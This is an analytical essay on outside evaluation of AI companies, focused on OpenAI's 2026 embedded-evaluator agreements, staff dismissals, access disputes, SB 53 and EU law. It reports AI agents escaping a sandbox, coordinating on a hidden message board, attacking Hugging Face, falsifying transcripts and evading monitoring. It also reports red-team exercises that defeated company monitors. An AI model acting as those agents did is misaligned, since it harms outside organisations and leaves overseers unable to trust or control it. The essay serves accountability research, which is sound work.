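5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. This includes data, tools, offices and candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but not customers' sensitive data.

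The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Joy Buolamwini and Miles Brundage. Some had a professional interest in the result. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, runs Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that OpenAI later chose as an evaluator. Such signatories would want deep access and secure funding, though the rule against other business with AI companies would also exclude some of their competitors and perhaps some of their friends. The signatories described embedding as a complement to public transparency and wider access for researchers.

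### The dismissal of METR's contact at OpenAI

Within two weeks of the open letter, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on it too. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

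OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds that the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

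Korbak's account is different. He says OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend themselves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies at the company. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that Korbak tried to follow those policies as they then stood. Balesni had been discussing limits on hard-to-monitor models with people at other companies. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this and that he removed sensitive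 details before sharing documents. Wang says she had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She says she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story to the press about a new model.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Korbak's and OpenAI's accounts could both be true, because "the way I communicated with METR" could mean that he told METR something he had no permission to share. Companies dismiss people for that, sometimes fairly. But OpenAI's statement gives no example of a forbidden disclosure, so neither its remaining staff nor the public can compare what he did with the rules.

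The uncertainty is a problem for outside evaluators, whatever the truth about the three. An evaluator who arrives at a company doesn't know what records exist or which of them are misleading. Staff can tell her that a set of transcripts is incomplete, or that nobody on the team trusts a certain test. If they fear being fired for a careless remark, they will tell her only what managers have cleared, and she will learn little beyond what is in the official documents. Korbak and colleagues make this argument, writing that everyone still at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". They are hardly neutral, and their claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak is so far only an impression, though a plausible one. Even in 2025, METR had managed to interview only one Anthropic employee before it published its review.

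The open letter's signatories wanted evaluators protected from retaliation, but their condition left out the employees who talk to evaluators. Evaluators from METR can return to METR if a company objects to their work, whereas an employee may lose a salary and a career. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as a warning about self-policing in general. He works with AI whistleblowers, so he is likely to see the affair from the researchers' side.

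The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors could see. OpenAI signed up METR again six weeks later, but that does not settle whether it restricted auditors' access.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo was to send six people for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI broke this question down into four claims for Apollo to check:

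1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them to try.
3. Models have not tried during use inside the company.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

METR was to look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors had missed, in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR could set its own priorities, but only within that run. Transluce was to spend six weeks, starting in early December, judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing a task as intended).

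Goodfire specialises in analysing models' internals, and its agreement would let an outside company do white-box work on a closed system. Charnock and colleagues could not find any evaluator doing this in January. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal shows some independence, though Goodfire may also know that OpenAI could make another offer.

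The table compares the published terms with the open letter. The most detailed terms come from Apollo and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| The letter's condition | Terms that help to meet it | Terms that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Transluce accepts no payment and has editorial control of its report | OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
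| Several organisations | OpenAI chose four, with different methods | All four study the alignment and safeguards of models, so other harms, such as bias, are left out |
| Openness | Apollo and Transluce may explain publicly how restrictions affected their work; Transluce may take concerns directly to a committee of directors | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
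| Protection from retaliation | OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access |
| A senior employee's access | Evaluators can see some unreleased models, checkpoints, unedited reasoning and training records | OpenAI selects the models and records; Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |

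Transluce's agreement allows redaction of non-public information in general, which is broader than the "critical interests" the letter's signatories would let a company protect. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, including the evidence for her conclusions. Transluce can report that redactions affected those conclusions, but readers won't know what is missing.

Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which may be the most useful term in its agreement. Directors who learn about the company mostly from its executives will have a second source of information, as Schuett wanted internal auditors to provide, and this source is not employed by OpenAI. The public will have to trust the directors to act on the findings. Because nobody outside OpenAI can test the internal-only models, the directors may be the only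 readers able to act on problems found in them.

### Contact with employees

Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if the system's logs show the gap. Without the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement, known as an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

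The rule has some merit, because employees get things wrong and a rumour in a published safety report could seriously harm a company. A financial auditor would also want to see the records. But the rule works best for facts that leave records, and there may be no record of an engineer's opinion that her team is cutting corners to meet a deadline.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports another restriction on contact. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. A worried employee therefore can't use Apollo as a confidential channel. The restriction does supply part of what the three dismissed researchers had asked for, a clear rule about who may talk to outsiders, though the rule is clear because it is narrow.

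Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees "help you find your blind spots". Access to Slack would let evaluators see what staff say to each other when they are not preparing answers for an evaluator. OpenAI would presumably hesitate to grant access for the same reason.

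### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators and share what it learned. Raila also said that evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said that the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce's terms partly support Raila's expectation of deeper relationships, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

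OpenAI had existing terms to work from, even though no standard binds the industry. AI Evaluator Forum had already published a set of operating terms called AEF-1. METR had used it for its report on AI agents in May, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions at OpenAI. The open letter had also set out its five conditions two months before the announcement. OpenAI could have adopted them, or explained which it rejected and why.

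Caution about security is a better defence. METR disclosed in its *Updates* in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an obvious target, so it is reasonable for OpenAI to make Transluce work on OpenAI's premises and devices. But security doesn't justify requiring an approved evaluator who is already in the building to get permission to talk to an engineer.

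Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily signing the agreements with credible organisations, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's September promise. Transluce agrees, at least about its own pilot, writing that its access "is not comparable to" employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitment under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the Accord, in which case a company can keep its word to the government while giving evaluators much less than its chief executive publicly offered them.

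The visits are longer than in the past. Six weeks is about 30 working days, while Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 for testing a model, and METR had six days for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo's four months would be long enough for a serious study of how OpenAI trains its models. But four months is also slightly longer than the average gap between major releases, so OpenAI could launch its next model before Apollo finishes writing about the previous one.

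### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of their arrangement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He said OpenAI was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported on 5 December that the talks were continuing.

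OpenAI's announcement partly supports Meinke's account. For the first stage alone, OpenAI had promised Apollo access to selected public and unreleased models, in the plural, as well as monitoring systems and records of behaviour that the monitors had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI has offered less than it announced. Chen's reply suggests that this was only a starting point, and a staged pilot could widen later. But Nightingale's researchers wrote, in a memo that Faisal quotes, that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

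Apollo could learn from one part of one model's training whether that part rewarded the model for subversion, but not what other models had done in months of use inside the company, which is a separate claim on OpenAI's list. If Apollo went ahead anyway, OpenAI could end up with an honest report on a narrow question, and readers who remembered only that Apollo had spent four months at OpenAI might think it answered the broader one.

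Apollo could object before its final report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Publicity is a sanction in Bovens's sense, but Apollo has almost no others. Apollo can embarrass OpenAI or leave, and if it leaves, the public loses whatever the evaluators might have found.

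The quarrel is awkward for OpenAI's wider position on regulation, which depends on outside organisations being satisfied with what they can see. According to Faisal, the company has argued that the American government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting such organisations.

### What evaluators have published so far

Apollo and Transluce had barely started by early December, so the published results come from METR's earlier visits and reviews. Some of the clearest results are about monitoring systems, which watch the AI agents a company uses internally and raise an alarm when one misbehaves. In March 2026 a METR employee reported on three weeks spent trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by one METR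 employee and one Redwood Research employee. METR says both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Testing monitors suits a short visit. An evaluator who gets past a monitor proves that it can be done, without needing a theory of the model's motives, and gives the company a specific weakness to fix. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret, because three weeks may not have been enough or a more capable model might have succeeded.

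METR has also reviewed two parts of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. It published a review of the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings on 20 October, and a review of the section on the risks of automating research and development on 5 November. NPR reports that METR's account of Anthropic using AI to significantly speed up model development has raised concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors without much human help. Some readers called for new regulation.

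In both reviews, METR examined an argument that Anthropic had written. When METR reviewed the same subject in May, for an earlier risk report, Anthropic gave it some non-public materials. This type of review is well suited to catching bad reasoning, but less suited to finding risks the company never thought to write about. To find those, an evaluator has to be free to look around.

### Access and evidence

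Less than two weeks after Altman's pledge, the American think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which discusses how to make outside evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. Its title states the main objection. Access gives an evaluator the chance to collect evidence, but what she collects may be too little, or about the wrong thing, to support the claim she is checking.

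OpenAI's claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use is a good example. A single clear attempt would refute it. To support it, Apollo might read n records of the models' work, chosen at random, and find no attempts. If the true share of records containing an attempt is p, the chance of finding none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If this chance is set at 5 percent, p is about 3 ÷ n. After reading 3,000 clean records, Apollo could therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 record in 1,000 contains an attempt. If the models produced a million records in the period, that result would still be compatible with nearly 1,000 attempts.

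The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise an attempt. In July some agents were already learning to falsify their transcripts, and the investigators needed another AI model to help read them. The calculation further assumes that Apollo samples from all the records. If OpenAI supplies records from only one part of one model's training, Apollo could read them all and still have no estimate for the rest.

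## Can external transparency replace internal review?

The agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 add outside scrutiny to the company's own reviews and leave its internal committees in place. Some critics want to go further. If outsiders can hold a company to account better than its own staff can, internal review may contribute little except the appearance of care. The argument for replacing it has four premises:

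1. Internal reviewers have a conflict of interest that makes their conclusions unreliable.
2. Outsiders have less of a conflict.
3. Outsiders can see enough to judge the company.
4. What outsiders find has consequences for the company.

### Are internal reviewers too conflicted?

Google's dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell supports the first premise. Some of the best evidence against it comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, though the dates and reasons for the delays are not public.

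A defender of the replacement argument can reply that this committee is a poor example of internal review. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured its powers in 2025 as a condition of letting OpenAI restructure, and Kolter is the only director who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent but not on the company's. On this view, the committee works because outsiders made it more independent of the company. That may be true, but the committee still has the power to delay a release, which METR and Apollo lack.

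Internal reviewers also make mistakes that have little to do with conflicts of interest. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a hacking test and advised that stopping the test "was not required". They may have been protecting the schedule, or they may have misjudged the danger. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

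### Are outsiders more independent?

Outside evaluators are usually freer than employees to criticise a company, as METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic show. But they depend on companies inviting them back, and the field is small enough that evaluators, regulators and developers often hire one another's staff. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, lists 13 writers and five advisers. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives companies' incident reports, and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI.

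Such moves are not improper, and the state office needs people who understand the technology, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry in either direction.

Defenders of the second premise can point to Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose or paid them. But the leading AI developers still choose most of their own evaluators. The premise is true in that METR is more independent than a company's employees, but METR is less independent than a court.

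### Can outsiders see enough?

The attack on Hugging Face showed what insiders and outsiders could each see. As early as May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board but did not understand why this mattered. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing three days later. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without any access to OpenAI's systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own tests.

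OpenAI's staff missed the clues they had, and Hugging Face saw the damage but not its source. Supporters of replacing internal review would argue that outsiders should have been at OpenAI in May. An experienced evaluator might well have recognised the message board as a warning, but only if she had been there at the right time and had known which of many experiments to examine.

Permanent outside monitoring would solve the problem of timing, but it is expensive and partly beyond current methods. It would also weaken the second premise, because an outsider who watched every experiment for years would be doing an internal reviewer's job and depend on the goodwill of the same colleagues. She still could not read records that nobody had made. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack.

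### Seeing a system and governing it

The fourth premise matters most because accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires possible consequences as well as information. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford examined the gap between information and consequences in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), an article on the limits of algorithmic transparency. They question the common assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and therefore be able to control it.

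External transparency can fail at several points. A person can look at a system without understanding it, as a job applicant would if a company showed her the weights of its hiring program. A company can also publish so much that readers miss the important part. Even an accurate description goes out of date when the system changes. And a reader who understands the system may have no power to change what the company does.

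Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency often leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on the information. The novelist from earlier sections might learn that a developer had trained its model on her book but be unable to afford to sue. Ananny and Crawford do not dismiss disclosure as useless, but they want people to examine how an algorithm, the staff who run it and the institutions that use it work together, because looking inside the algorithm alone will not show who has the power to change it.

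Meehan (2023), in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, calls the link between transparency and accountability "tenuous". She wants a funded government agency that commissions audits from independent researchers and can fine companies and their leaders. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes a similar case, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity.

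Disclosure did not solve the whole problem in these examples, but it may still have had an effect. Obesity, for instance, might be more common without the labels. A better test would compare companies whose problems an audit made public with similar companies that the audit did not cover.

### The follow-up to the Gender Shades audit

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini came close to such a test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The year before, in an audit called Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru had tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They ran programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and published the error rates with the companies' names. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, and none was wrong more than 0.8 percent of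 the time on lighter-skinned men.

After the three companies updated their programs, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
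| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit had improved a great deal, while the two it had not named, Amazon and Kairos, made more errors than any of them. If the improvement had come from better technology across the industry, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. This is good evidence that publicity led the named companies to improve.

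The comparison is limited because it covers only five companies, which were not randomly assigned to the two groups. There is no earlier measurement for Amazon and Kairos, so they may also have improved from an even worse start. The companies knew about the first audit and could have focused on the kind of photographs it used.

The circumstances also favoured the auditors. They had one clear number for each company, anyone with the photographs could check it, and the companies could reduce the errors without giving up a profitable product. A company would lose far more by accepting a finding that it should delay its most advanced model. Even in this case, publicity did not work on every company. Amazon disputed the follow-up's methods when it was audited.

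### Promises that nobody monitored

Publicity was less effective at getting AI companies to keep the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, which included testing by outside experts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored each company's public record against its promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored at least 60 percent.

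Many of the commitments were so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues found a more basic design flaw in the lack of any system for monitoring the companies' actions or reporting them to the public. More than two years later, outsiders still could not establish much of what the companies had done. A low score may therefore mean that a company broke its promises or only that it kept them without disclosing it.

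The companies in the Gender Shades audit had to expect that someone would repeat the test. Those that signed the White House commitments didn't expect this, yet some still scored quite well, perhaps because they cared about the commitments or because the largest companies attract the most attention. A high score offered limited reassurance, since OpenAI led the ranking a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

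### Audit washing

An audit can also reduce the pressure on a company. Critics use the term audit washing for a weak or narrow audit that makes a company appear accountable. Suppose the maker of the hiring program pays an auditor to compare applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The program passes, and the company advertises it as "independently audited for bias". But the program discriminates against applicants with career breaks, which the auditor never tested. Her report may be accurate and state its scope clearly, but employers who see only the advertisement will stop asking whether the program discriminates.

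Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that internal audit "easily becomes safety-washing" and that external audit is better but needs credible standards. Without them, a company can choose an auditor whose method it will pass. If this happens often, replacing internal review with external audits could leave people worse off.

### Outside evaluation under European law

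Legal duties can carry consequences that publicity cannot. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can follow its Code of Practice to show that they comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators as well as internal evaluations. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been assessed, or if the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty.

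The second exception could matter a lot while so few organisations can do the work. But the European Commission does not have to rely on evaluators invited by a developer. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model, evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers meet the fourth premise on paper, although the Commission has held them for only four months.

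### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), in force since January 2026, relies more heavily on companies to check themselves. Companies that develop the most computationally demanding models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. A company that used no such evaluators could comply by saying so. According to LegiPlex, a bill tracker, a version of the bill would have required annual independent third-party audits, but the enacted law does not.

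Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, tips from employees and its own suspicions.

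Outsiders can use the published documents to raise such suspicions. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including those on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could compare OpenAI's conduct with a written promise, which outsiders could not do for many of the White House commitments, but it cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53.

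Enforceable promises also give companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain compared it with the company's older Preparedness Framework, which remains in effect. The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, whereas under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older document also covers models used inside the company, while the new one applies largely to models released outside it.

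OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53 because, according to state officials, it fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

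A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can be a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED interprets the exclusion for such tests as covering OpenAI's test, but this is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception. Any report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

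After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Similar laws in New York and Illinois also cover incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### Protection for whistleblowers

A state without inspectors inside a company needs employees to tell it what is happening there. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

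LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the protections valuable but incomplete. They cover any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but only an ill-defined group when the report concerns a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Contractors, who often do safety testing, and outside evaluators are not covered. The state can fine a company no more than $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a business with revenue above $500 million, although the employee can also sue for damages.

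Another gap in SB 53 is that its list of people who may receive a report does not include independent evaluators. An employee who told METR about a broken monitor could not rely on the law if the company dismissed her for it. The dispute over Korbak's dismissal concerned this kind of conversation. Legislators could close the gap by adding evaluators to the list, or at least those the company has already admitted to its offices.

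### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It seeks penalties and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

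The suit has already shown that legal power can add to outside scrutiny. METR's investigation covered about a week of agents' activity, on terms that OpenAI had agreed to. The attorney general's office questioned OpenAI more broadly about its testing, and says the company admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

The state says that even with subpoenas it got little from OpenAI beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A court can order OpenAI to produce more, whereas METR could only have reported the refusal. Alabama had issued its own subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

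California has not yet proved its allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He has a point, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain still considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

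Courts are also slow. California filed suit four months after the attack, and a contested case can last for years. OpenAI could release several more generations of models before a judge decides whether its testing in July 2026 was lawful.

### The proposed audit standards board

A regulator or court that wants to rely on an audit needs to know what a competent audit includes. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board to set these requirements and keep them up to date. They doubt fixed standards would last, because ChatGPT's underlying models and the ways people could use them changed completely within about a year.

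Under the board's standards, auditors would examine how a company builds its models as well as the finished products, much as regulators oversee the whole process of making a drug. They would also assess safety culture, as American aviation regulators do when they consider how employees perceive their company's attitude to safety. An auditor who had asked similar questions at OpenAI before July might have learned what one employee said afterwards, that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

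Such a standards board would make audit washing harder, since a company could no longer pass by choosing an easy test. But Manheim and colleagues warn that industries can capture the bodies that set their standards, and AI companies employ many of the people who understand the subject best. The board would also need a law or a regulator to make companies submit to audits. It is still only a proposal, and the standard terms that AI Evaluator Forum has published are voluntary and mostly concern the conditions under which evaluators work.

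Brundage and colleagues note that rigorous oversight in other industries often began only after a major disaster, as it did for financial auditors after Enron.

### Why outsiders need internal reviewers

The replacement argument is weakest in its third and fourth premises. Outsiders see enough only with extensive help from the company, and their findings have consequences only when buyers, regulators or courts act on them. This suggests a rival view, that internal and external checks depend on each other. Brundage and colleagues hold this view, although they want much deeper outside audits than companies now allow. They write that auditing complements internal safety practices and regulation and "doesn't replace them".

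Outsiders work largely from records that insiders create. METR reconstructed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents from transcripts the company had kept, and it found the error in Anthropic's sabotage report because Anthropic had written out its reasoning. California could not accuse OpenAI of breaking its internal policies if OpenAI had none. If OpenAI abolished its safety teams, outside evaluators would have fewer test results and incident reports to examine, and no staff responsible for explaining them.

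Outsiders also need someone inside the company to fix the problems they find. Raji and Buolamwini could measure the errors in Microsoft's face-analysis program, but Microsoft's engineers had to correct them. A company without internal reviewers would have to wait for the next outside audit to learn whether a repair had worked.

External transparency can also strengthen internal review. Suppose a reviewer inside the hiring company discovers the problem with career breaks and asks for a delay. If nobody else is likely to notice, her manager can weigh a sure loss of sales against a remote risk of embarrassment. If an independent auditor will test career breaks next month, the manager has to choose between a delay now and a public failure later. The reviewer has the same evidence in both cases but much more leverage in the second.

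SB 53 works partly by strengthening internal review. If a company's published framework gives its safety committee a role, managers who bypass the committee risk a fine. Large developers must also give certain employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, and share the reports with directors at least every quarter. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be the best example of outsiders strengthening an internal body, but Kolter's testimony does not establish that the company would have refused the two delays without its agreements with the attorneys general.

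### The risk that staff write less down

Outside scrutiny could also weaken internal review. An engineer who warns in writing that a test environment is insecure helps her colleagues, but she may also be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. The company's lawyers might prefer that she raise the problem in conversation. If enough staff do so, the written record will show fewer problems, but the company will be harder to audit and its staff will be more likely to forget past mistakes.

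Google's conduct outside AI safety shows that the worry is realistic. For years the company let many internal chats disappear after a day and trained employees to avoid words that might look bad in an antitrust case. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. The effect could be smaller in AI testing, because safety engineers need records for their own work and sales executives may not. OpenAI's narrower framework is only indirect evidence that staff would record less in private, since it shows only that the company promised less in public.

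Auditors can treat a missing record as a failed check. If OpenAI told an evaluator that a monitor had run on every test, but OpenAI had no logs to prove it, the evaluator could report the claim as unsupported. Managers would then have a reason to keep the logs. This works for records that any competent company should have, but not when an engineer decides against emailing a concern, because auditors would have no reason to expect that email.

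Legislators can also make candour less risky. SB 53 does not penalise a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. It also exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and assessments of models used inside the company from California's public records law. Staff may write more frankly for a state office that keeps their reports confidential, but the public cannot use those reports to check whether the office acted on them.
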